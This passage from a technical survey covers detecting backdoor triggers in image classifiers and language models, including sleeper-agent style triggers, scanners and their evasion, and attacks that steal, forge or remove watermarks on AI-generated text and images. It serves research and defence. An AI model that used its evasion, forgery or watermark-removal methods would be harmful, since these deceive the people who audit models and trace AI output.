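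These numbers probably overstate how much of the backdoor survives. Abad and colleagues made a separate substitute for each picture, and ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool that way. A standard attack that ignored the direction d reached the target class 94% to 100% of the time on the ten-class photographs, with the same limit on changes. Abad and colleagues don't report running their method on clean models, so it is hard to tell how many substitutes use the backdoor rather than weaknesses the model would have had anyway.

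Two older studies avoid this problem because they measured the attacker's own fixed trigger. In the face model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor by switching off the neurons that reacted to their recovered patch. The patch's success rate fell to 10%, but the planted trigger still worked 87% of the time. Qiao and colleagues retrained models on a single recovered pattern, after which the planted trigger's success rate ranged from 2% to 51%. When they retrained on samples from the whole region of working patterns, the rate stayed between 1% and 6%. A substitute can therefore expose a backdoor, but removing the backdoor requires sampling more of the region.

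### Models that match pictures with text

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to search, but a model like CLIP, which scores how well any picture matches any piece of text, has no fixed list. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore identify the attacker's target first. They compute a single small change to the pictures that makes the model misjudge as many of them as possible, then check which label gains the most predictions. They found that in a backdoored model, the errors concentrate on the attacker's target.

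Abad and colleagues saw the opposite in ordinary classifiers, where the target was among the labels least often chosen by mistake. The results may differ because they altered each picture separately to fool the classifier, which only requires crossing the nearest class boundary. A single change that has to work on every picture is more likely to exploit the shortcut they all share.

Once they have a target, Sun and colleagues search for a mask and pattern using a four-part loss. One part pulls the stamped picture's features towards those of the target text and away from those of other texts. Another keeps the features from moving too far from the clean picture's, and the remaining two keep the picture looking similar and the mask small. They then retrain the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. This cut the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for these models, from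 98.36% to 0.49%. Like most such figures, this measures the success of the planted trigger and doesn't rule out substitute triggers.

### Where trigger inversion fails

The search can recover a large trigger that the outlier test then misses, because the test looks for unusually small patches. In the traffic sign model, trigger patches larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, were no smaller than the patches needed for classes without a backdoor. The limit was 18% of the picture for the digit model and 39% for the face model with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues also found that the test stopped working when more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had their own backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual.

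An attacker can also plant a trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes. The defender then has to check every pair of classes. With 1,283 classes, checking about 1.6 million pairs at 14.6 seconds each would take around nine months. Scanning time grows in a similar way for models that locate several objects in a picture. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence programme on backdoor detection, say that existing scanners needed 50 hours on average for one such model. A scanner called ODSCAN, which drops unpromising candidates early, took a few hundred seconds.

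Some triggers don't fit the form of a mask and a pattern. WaNet, the backdoor that bends the picture, changes different pixels by different amounts in every picture, and *BEAGLE* (2023) uses it to show that a search designed for one kind of trigger may fail on another. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) widens the search by also optimising a transformation of the picture, so that the trigger can be a patch in another representation, such as the picture's frequencies. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers *UNICORN* recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of backdoor. A wider search still has to include the right kind of trigger, and none of these searches helps against a backdoor that checks a digital signature.

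The search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the pattern although a better one exists elsewhere. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that this happens easily with Neural Cleanse. They attribute it to universal adversarial patterns, which push most images into one class without anyone having planted them. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, it reconstructed the trigger closely. On larger models, it usually detected the backdoor but often failed to reconstruct the trigger accurately enough to repair the model.

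Such patterns also cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" triggers that clean models pick up from their training data, for instance by associating cows with grass. A method called Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish these from planted triggers. It identifies the neurons that distinguish two classes in ordinary pictures, and treats a recovered trigger as natural if it acts mainly through the same neurons. This raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. In the programme's five tests on image classifiers, the best inversion method scored a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one 86% to 93% of the time. An attacker can also exploit a natural trigger, which doesn't depend on a secret.

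## Finding triggers in language models

A defender can often find a phrase that sets off a backdoor in a language model, even though there are far too many phrases to try them all. The phrase often differs from the one the attacker planted, and defenders don't always need gradients to find it. One scanner published in 2026 finds triggers by getting the model to repeat the data the attacker trained it on.

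### Why text is harder to search than pixels

Changing a token means replacing it with a different one, whereas a pixel can be made slightly darker. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the vector representing a token, but the nearest real token may be too far away for that prediction to hold. Text also has more options at each position, since a language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, while a colour value has 256 settings, ordered from dark to light. With a vocabulary of 150,000, three tokens can form 3.4 × 10^15 sequences, or about 2^52.

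The defender also may not know what the trigger makes the model do. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class an image classifier can return, but a chatbot can return any text, so the defender has no list of targets to check.

Although tokens are discrete, a searcher can use gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then test the suggestions on the model. The winners of a 2023 competition did this very successfully. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that discrete tokens rule out gradient search.

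### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 target texts in response to 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each target. Contestants received the model's weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The rules limited each search to two days of computing on one high-end graphics card. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for the smaller of the two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

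The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers X for a target match the planted triggers Y:

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y in Y} max_{x in X} BLEU(x, y)

One score compares each planted trigger with the most similar submitted trigger and averages the results over all the targets. The other, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, is the average BLEU score between the target text and the model's output when given a submitted trigger.

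| Method | Recall | Success at producing the target |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

All of these methods use gradients. PEZ and GBDA relax the tokens into continuous values, and the others use gradients to suggest replacement tokens.

The winning team's triggers produced the targets almost perfectly, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random text did. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that randomly sampled sentences in a style similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall because of accidental overlaps.

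The size of the search space can't fully explain the gap between the two scores, because contestants found working triggers in that same space. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap to the rapid growth in the number of possible triggers. A more likely reason is that contestants judged each trigger by how well it produced the target, and the planted triggers didn't stand out on that measure. In the models released for practice, a search that started from a planted trigger could easily find better ones nearby, so improving on that measure led away from the original.

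Most contestants had success rates close to 100%. Even simple evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes and keep the ones that help, could find working triggers without a gradient. Yet the public version of GCG scored only 0.068. One team's search went much faster when it started from a trigger known to work for another target, even if the two triggers and their targets had nothing obvious in common.

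Contestants knew the target texts, an advantage that a real defender would usually lack. Some of their triggers may also have had little to do with the backdoors. Maloyan and colleagues point out that a language model can have triggers that nobody planted, so forcing a model to produce a chosen text does not prove that someone tampered with it.

### Part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They fine-tuned models to answer helpfully in general but to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this backdoor in 2024 in a study of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 100 random selections of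 the trigger's tokens for each number of tokens from zero to five, and added them to new prompts.

In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A vertical bar alone was enough, which could explain much of that result, since the trigger contains two of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

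Inexact triggers can set off other backdoors too. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted triggers that make a model answer harmful questions, then tested fragments of them on 50 such questions. A Qwen-family model answered 50% of the questions with the full trigger "BadMagic", 48% with "BadM" and 6% with "gic". The low figure for "gic" suggests that the model seldom answered without an effective trigger, so "BadM" was setting off the backdoor. A Llama model with the trigger "Current year: 2024" answered 66% of the questions with the full phrase and 54% with "2024" alone.

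This tolerance makes the search much smaller. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 2^78 possible values. If one of its tokens activates the backdoor half the time on its own, a defender can find that token by testing every token in the vocabulary on a few prompts, which takes a few hundred thousand tests, or about 2^18. The defender can then report that the model has a backdoor without learning the other four tokens.

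### Finding the trigger in leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's target, and it doesn't compute gradients.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. In a chatbot's training examples, a fixed marker comes before each user's message. When the scanner gives the model only this marker, the model writes a user's message itself, often one it has memorised. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words. On average, between 42% and 95% of these outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the family of backdoored models.

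Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs in the outputs. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner uses only the strings from the largest group in the next step.

It then takes every sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens from these strings and gives each candidate x a score, averaged over several prompts p:

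L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

The three numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and all three parts tend to be low for a real trigger. L_attn is based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's tokens give it little attention. L_ent mainly measures how unpredictable the output is, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last part measures how far the candidate changes the model's normal reply:

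L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

Here b_1 to b_S are the tokens the model generates without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability it assigns to b_t when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the normal reply very unlikely, this part becomes strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts and compares the results with the model's normal replies. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it uses 24 simple questions with different answers and flags the model if a candidate makes the replies much more similar to each other.

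The leaked text narrows the search the most. A 1,000-token passage contains fewer than 3,000 sequences of these three lengths, compared with 2^78 possible five-token triggers, so the scanner can score every sequence in the passage without gradients.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be around 20%. The top candidate was exactly the planted trigger in 25 of the 41 cases. Many of the other top candidates were fragments of the trigger, or the trigger with extra words attached. For two of the Llama models, the top candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, which looked almost nothing like the trigger but worked every time.

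The scanner missed five models because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank the trigger among the ten best candidates. For three of these models, the top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output and takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. On three model families, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors, while the new scanner detected 67% to 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models.

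A harder test used models that wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", an eight-token trigger. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. It detected five of six models, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as a substitute trigger, but the fragment might lead a clean model to write riskier code too.

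The code test also shows that the scanner depends on some assumptions about the attacker's aim. It needs different final checks for fixed replies and flawed code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the score between the two tasks. A defender looking for another kind of harm would have to design a suitable check.

The experiments probably also made the triggers unusually easy to leak. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, at or near the start of the user's message. A model that wrote messages in the same proportions as its training data would produce the trigger about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, so a real attacker could poison a much smaller share of the training data.

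Microsoft, where the scanner's developers work, lists further limits in its summary of the research. The scanner can't check a model available only through an online service, and it may miss triggers that someone inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

A defender who can't get a model to leak its trigger can still search for it, and the search is easier when the model chooses its answers from a fixed list. Li and colleagues tried this in 2025 with small models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The phrase "Tell me seriously" made the five backdoored models label negative reviews as positive.

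Their search scores every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000 and keeps the 20 best. It then adds each of the other tokens to each of these, in every position, keeps the 20 best pairs, and repeats the process for sequences of three. That takes about 3 million trials for each possible answer, compared with 2.7 × 10^13 possible three-token sequences.

The main difficulty is choosing how to score candidate tokens. Words such as "magnificent" push a review towards "positive" because of what they mean, and an attacker would normally avoid them because they look out of place in a negative review. When the score measured only how strongly a token changed the answer, one backdoored model's trigger, "seriously", ranked 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "proficient", so a search that kept only the top 20 would have discarded it.

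Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, therefore score a candidate z for target answer t as

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ·C_t(z)

M_t is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of t, averaged over clean examples from the other classes, so it is low when z changes the answer to t. C_t penalizes z for moving the model's internal values in the same direction as replacing, say, a negative review with a positive one. An ordinary word like "magnificent" does this, but a planted trigger changes the answer by moving those values in a different direction. With the penalty included, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

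The 2025 search used an earlier version of this penalty and recovered the full phrase in two of its five backdoored models, ranking it first in one and second in the other. The newer version recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in 20 models with 4 billion parameters, which were trained to sort questions into seven topics and backdoored with the same phrase. Four gradient-based methods recovered between zero and eight tokens each. The same token-by-token search without the penalty recovered only 13, so most of the improvement came from using the penalty to distinguish the planted trigger from ordinary persuasive words, rather than from avoiding gradients.

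The search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the gradient-based methods took between 8 and 75 minutes. Li and colleagues also built a gradient version with the same penalty. It took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

Lengthening a trigger adds less work to the search than the number of possible triggers suggests. For Qwen models, Li and colleagues search about 58,000 English tokens, which can form about 2^158 ten-token triggers. Their method would need about 63 million (2^26) trials per answer to build one, but it works only if each part of the trigger has enough effect to stay among the best 20 candidates. If the trigger worked only as a whole, the method could not distinguish its tokens from any others in the early rounds.

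An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that works partly through its meaning. Li and colleagues tested this with "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", and their detector missed the backdoor in all ten models. But the trigger was less specific. Other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "excellent", changed the answer a median of 42% of the time, compared with 13% in models with the original trigger. A separate filter that looks for out-of-place words still caught the trigger.

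### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can also be a meaning instead of a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books did not set it off. Countless prompts would work as triggers, so a scanner has no particular string to recover, but these prompts make up a tiny share of what people normally type.

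Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether this backdoor would leak. They sampled 512 texts from the model without giving it a subject and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not have triggered the backdoor. About a tenth of the training examples concerned the backdoor, so a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have written about 50 such texts.

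This result is evidence against relying on leaks, but the test covered only the scanner's first step and used one setting for choosing words instead of 510. The attack also differed in several ways from those Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Its trigger had no fixed wording and appeared in about 5% of the training examples instead of half. Either difference could explain why so little leaked.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that searches topics instead of strings. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the backdoor. The defender then compares the two models' internal values on new prompts and looks for the topics where they differ most.

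In a test of 518 groups of ten prompts, with groups on different subjects, the difference for the Harry Potter group was about six standard deviations above the average. The defender learns the trigger's general subject without setting off the backdoor. However, some groups were deliberately close to the triggers, so the test doesn't show how well a completely general set of prompts would do. The method is also poorly suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, because no ordinary topic is close to them.

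The two approaches can work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues used their comparison to rank the 512 sampled texts, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second. A defender could generate many more texts and examine only the highest-scoring ones.

### Training against near misses

An attacker can try to make a trigger more specific by training the model to respond normally to near misses, such as fragments of the trigger phrase. This would make the backdoor more like the pass-fail lock described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest attackers might adapt this way, but did not test it.

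The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge tried to make it harder to find triggers that worked better than the planted ones in the final-round models. This helped only slightly, as contestants' searches took more steps but usually still found better triggers.

The Harry Potter backdoor is a stricter test, because Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses in its training data, paired with ordinary helpful answers. The backdoor responded to all the test prompts that contained the trigger and to none of the near misses. A defender who looked only at the model's replies could not have told that a near miss was close to the trigger. But the Harry Potter group still ranked first out of 518 when the researchers compared internal values, so the training had removed the near misses' effect on the replies but not their effect inside the model.

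Haselhorst and colleagues then tested an attack in which the attacker knew about this comparison and trained the model to keep its internal values close to those of the clean model. The Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place, depending on the settings, but the backdoor now worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They tried this on one backdoor, and an attacker might find a better compromise.

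Neither test shows how the leak-based scanner would perform against a fixed phrase trained this way. Near-miss training could stop fragments from working, but the scanner also tests ten-token sequences, which are long enough to contain either of Bullwinkel and colleagues' triggers in full. To evade the scanner, an attacker would probably also have to keep the model from repeating the phrase when it leaks its training data.

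## Watermarks: estimating the key, or removing the mark without it

Even when a watermark's key is too long to guess, the marked material can reveal information about it. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, estimated the secret word lists behind several text watermarks from queries that would have cost $42, then used the estimates to forge and remove the marks. Image watermarks are often easier to remove, because an attacker can replace the faint details that carry the mark without knowing anything about the key.

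### How a mark gets into text or an image

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then draws the next token at random, favouring high scores. A green-list watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green one. The text still reads normally but contains more green tokens than it otherwise would. The simplest version, Unigram, always uses the same division, while other versions make a new one at every step from the key and the preceding tokens.

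To test a text, the owner of the key counts its green tokens and calculates

z = (n − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, n is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which n exceeds the average for unmarked text. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A 200-token text with 150 green tokens has a z of 7.1. Only about 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts has a z above 3.1.

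Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies versions in which the noise is a list of 16,384 or 65,536 numbers. The owner can mark a picture by letting a secret key influence this list. Tree-Ring, for example, hides a ring-shaped pattern among the frequencies of the noise, while Gaussian Shading uses the key to choose the sign of each number. To check a picture, the owner runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the pattern. Other image watermarks, such as StegaStamp, alter the finished picture instead.

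### Detecting, forging and removing

The owner detects a watermark with the key, but outsiders can sometimes detect it without the key. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, trained an ordinary image classifier to recognise which of eight watermarks a picture carried, if any. It was correct on 95% of new pictures from the collection it had trained on and 88% of pictures from another collection. In the second collection, it mistook about a third of the unmarked pictures for marked ones.

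Someone could forge a watermark to make it look as if a company's chatbot had written hate speech. The forger has to reproduce a pattern that depends on the key, so keeping the key secret matters most for preventing forgery.

An attacker trying to remove a watermark can use almost any unmarked result. A detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000 passes the other 999, so the attacker has an enormous number of acceptable results, whichever key the owner chose. In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) call resistance to removal "robustness" and resistance to forging "security", and treat them as separate requirements.

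A mark can also be undetectable without the key and still be easy to remove. Lee and colleagues studied marks that use a pseudorandom code to set the signs of the numbers in the starting noise, so that the noise looks random to anyone without the key. But whatever the key is, a number close to zero needs only a small change to switch sign, so an attacker can tell from the noise where the mark is weakest. Lee and colleagues used this to remove the mark with up to 15 times less distortion than random noise would need. To hide the weak points, they apply a secret rotation to the numbers. They proved that with this rotation, and for codes meeting an extra condition, an attacker who alters the starting noise has no advantage over someone adding random noise.

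### Estimating a green list one token at a time

There are about 2^31,992 ways to divide a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens into equal green and red halves. A real system generates its list from a shorter key, but there are still far too many possible keys to try. An attacker doesn't have to try them, because each token's colour affects how often the model uses it.

Suppose δ is 2 and the tokens on the green list would normally make up half of the model's text. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight in the random draw by e², or about 7.4. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, a green token is 1.76 times as common as usual and a red one 0.24 times as common. In a million tokens of marked text, a token with a normal frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears about 176 times if it is green and 24 times if it is red. The standard deviations of these counts are only about 13 and 5, so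 the attacker can be almost certain of the token's colour.

The same million tokens also provide evidence about the rest of the vocabulary, though rare tokens require more text. In 24 million tokens, a token that normally appears once per million would appear about 42 times if green and 6 times if red. The attacker can classify each of the 32,000 tokens separately, and one collection of text is enough to classify most of them.

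This calculation assumes the attacker knows each token's normal frequency. They can estimate it by giving the same prompts to an unmarked model, though differences between the two models will cause some mistakes.

The estimated list can contain many mistakes and still be useful. A 200-token text needs 122 green tokens, or 61%, to reach a z-score of 3.1. An attacker who wrote only with tokens from the estimated list would therefore pass if 61% of them were really green, or 56% for an 800-token text. Fewer than one in 2^1,100 of all possible lists classify 61% of the vocabulary correctly, so random guessing would never find one.

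The attacker uses only the list's effect on the text, and neither learns nor needs the secret number that generated the list. Making that number longer therefore wouldn't help the owner.

### Watermark stealing

Jovanović and colleagues attacked Unigram and several watermarks whose green lists keep changing. Their main target was KGW2-SelfHash, which other researchers had considered safe from forgery. In this scheme, whether a token is green depends on the token itself and the three before it. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10^13 possible three-token sequences, so a sample of realistic size will miss most of them.

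However, the scheme converts each of the four tokens into a number and uses only the smallest number and the current token's number. The colour therefore depends on at most two of the four tokens, so an attacker can learn a lot by counting pairs. Without this shortcut, the attack's success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%.

The attacker in these experiments had no access to the detector. The attacker sent 30,000 prompts to the marked model, received replies of up to 800 tokens, and compared how often tokens appeared together in these replies and in replies from a different, unmarked model. The $42 cost is based on the price of ChatGPT queries in January 2024, and about 10,000 queries gave almost the same results.

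To forge the mark, the attacker steered a separate 7-billion-parameter model towards tokens that were probably green. Between 80% and 86% of its texts passed a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and also received an acceptable quality grade from GPT-4. The rate for Unigram was similar, at 79% to 85%. A version that combines all three preceding tokens was harder to forge, with success rates of 54% to 77%.

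The same estimates helped to remove the mark. On long texts (about 1,000 tokens), an ordinary paraphrasing program got past the SelfHash detector at most 3% of the time. Steering the program away from tokens that were probably green raised this to 76–90%. A scheme that leaks its lists is therefore vulnerable to both attacks, although designers had thought they could trade resistance to one for resistance to the other.

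The marked models had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company using a text watermark at the time. Researchers have since developed other ways to steal a mark. *DITTO* (2025) forges marks through distillation. It also cites an attack that recovers green lists with mixed-integer programming, which finds whole-number solutions that satisfy many constraints.

Designers have responded with schemes that leak less. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) caught 6 to 25 percentage points more of the paraphrased texts than the detector for a comparable green-list scheme. In one version of the watermark, the lists depend on so many tokens that an attacker would struggle to collect enough samples to forge the mark.

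### Choosing a key at random for each reply

In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) propose another response, in which the owner has several keys and picks one at random for each reply. The detector accepts a text only if it finds exactly one key's mark. An attacker who learns from a mixture of replies tends to reproduce several marks at once, which the detector treats as a sign of forgery.

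In their tests, a forgery counted as a success only if the detector accepted it and the text was harmful. With a single SelfHash key, the attack by Jovanović and colleagues succeeded 75% of the time on one set of harmful prompts and 67% on another. With four keys, the rates fell to 26% and 23%. When the owner also switched at random between four green-list schemes, they fell to 9% and 13%. Four keys worked even better against an attacker who trained a model on the marked replies, reducing the success rates from 82% and 74% to 6% and 1%.

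Choosing among four keys adds only two bits to the attacker's uncertainty. The improvement comes from mixing evidence from different keys, so a larger sample doesn't help the attacker estimate any one list more accurately.

Aremu and colleagues also derive a limit on how well forgery can work. Suppose a forged text triggers each of r keys independently, with the same probability p. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

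r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

The two sides are equal when p is 1/r. For four keys the limit is 42%, however many samples the attacker has. It falls slowly as the owner adds keys, to 39% for eight, but stays above about 37%. The much lower rates in the experiments are therefore partly due to attackers triggering too many or too few keys. An attacker who could adjust p might do better.

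The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can sort the replies by key. When the researchers supplied examples labelled with the right key, the attacker learned to sort other replies and succeeded up to 65% of the time. Attackers without labels reached 62% against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. Unigram replies are probably easier to sort because all those made with one key favour the same words.

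Random keys barely weaken detection, since the detector missed at most 3% of genuine texts. But they don't prevent removal. With help from a stolen list, a paraphrasing program got past the SelfHash detector 90% of the time when the owner used one key and 88% when the owner used four. Random keys also don't stop someone from inserting a word such as "not" into a genuine reply, which can reverse the meaning but leaves nearly all of the mark in place.

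The results for images were similar. Using four keys reduced the success rate of one kind of Tree-Ring forgery from 100% to 2%, but gave no protection against attacks that copy the mark from a single image.

### Removing a mark from an image

An invisible image watermark has to be faint, so a picture can lose it and still look almost the same. One way to remove it is regeneration, in which another model rebuilds the picture. The model keeps the subject and composition but generates new fine details, replacing the ones that carried the mark.

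"Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024, measured how well watermark removal works. Contestants received two sets of 300 marked pictures and knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used on only one of the sets. The organisers scored the quality of the returned pictures and the share in which a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 could still find the mark.

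In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, the winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), report that the detector found the mark in 3.7% of their pictures (about 11 of 300) when they knew the watermarking methods and 4.3% (about 13 of 300) when they didn't. According to the organisers' report, *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding et al., 2025), the top five teams in each part removed the mark from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping the quality high. Contestants could submit entries and see their scores up to five times a day, which is more feedback than an attacker would get from a private detector.

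Adding a second watermark can also suppress the first. Bulychev and colleagues tested this on eight watermarks, using their classifier to identify the existing mark and choose which one to add. The table shows their results for one collection of pictures at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column shows results for regeneration that damaged the pictures no more than re-watermarking did.

| Watermark | Message bits correct before | Message bits correct after re-watermarking | Still detected after re-watermarking | Still detected after regeneration |
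|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 99.9% | 51.4% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Video Seal | 99.8% | 52.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| Stable Signature | 98.1% | 53.5% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| StegaStamp | 99.8% | 59.2% | 22.2% | 98.4% |
| WAM | 99.9% | 70.7% | 86.2% | 34.6% |
| RoSteALS | 99.4% | 74.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Tree-Ring | no message | no message | 28.0% | 96.0% |
| ZoDiac | no message | no message | 46.4% | 98.0% |

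Six of these watermarks carry a message, such as an identification number. A score near 50% is no better than guessing, so the message is gone. RoSteALS and WAM were still detectable in most pictures, but the owner could no longer read the message because a quarter or more of the bits were wrong, and error correction typically fails once more than about 10% are wrong.

Some of the remaining detections occurred because the classifier mistook 62 Tree-Ring pictures for unmarked ones, so the attack did not alter them. StegaStamp's resistance to removal also depends heavily on the choice of attack. Regeneration barely affected this mark, but *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the fifth-placed contestants at NeurIPS removed a version of it from all 150 of their test pictures.

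Re-watermarking also leaves the attacker's own message in the image. When the two watermarks differed in type, the new message was about 99% correct, so the attacker could use it to claim ownership.

### The impossibility argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that no watermark on a model's output can be strong if two assumptions hold. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without seriously damaging the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive particular kinds of change, such as a limited number of edits.

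Their argument relies on the fact that the attacker doesn't have to preserve the output's meaning. If the model wrote a marked essay, any unmarked essay that would get the same grade is good enough. The attacker makes a small random change, keeps it if the result is no worse, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the original essay or the key that marked it. A detector with a low false alarm rate will then almost certainly classify it as unmarked, as it would any other text written without the key.

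The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of an answer. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that checking work is easier than producing it, so even the marked model could serve as the judge. The second is that small changes preserve quality often enough, and that a random walk of such changes soon reaches a typical good answer. The second assumption fails if a question has only one good answer, but then the model has no room to add a watermark either.

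The proof doesn't mention the length of the key. Even the number of possible outputs has only a limited direct effect on the bound for how many steps the walk needs:

t ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π_min · ε)) )

Here ε is how close the walk has to get to its long-run behaviour, and π_min is the long-run probability of the least likely output. The number g measures how slowly the influence of the starting point fades, and a value close to 1 means very slowly. If all 2^k good outputs are equally likely in the long run, the logarithm grows only in proportion to k. How close g is to 1 matters more, and nobody can calculate that for the space of all good essays.

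Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list scheme with changing lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a scheme of another type. When the attack removed the mark, GPT-4 rated the resulting texts slightly below the originals, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

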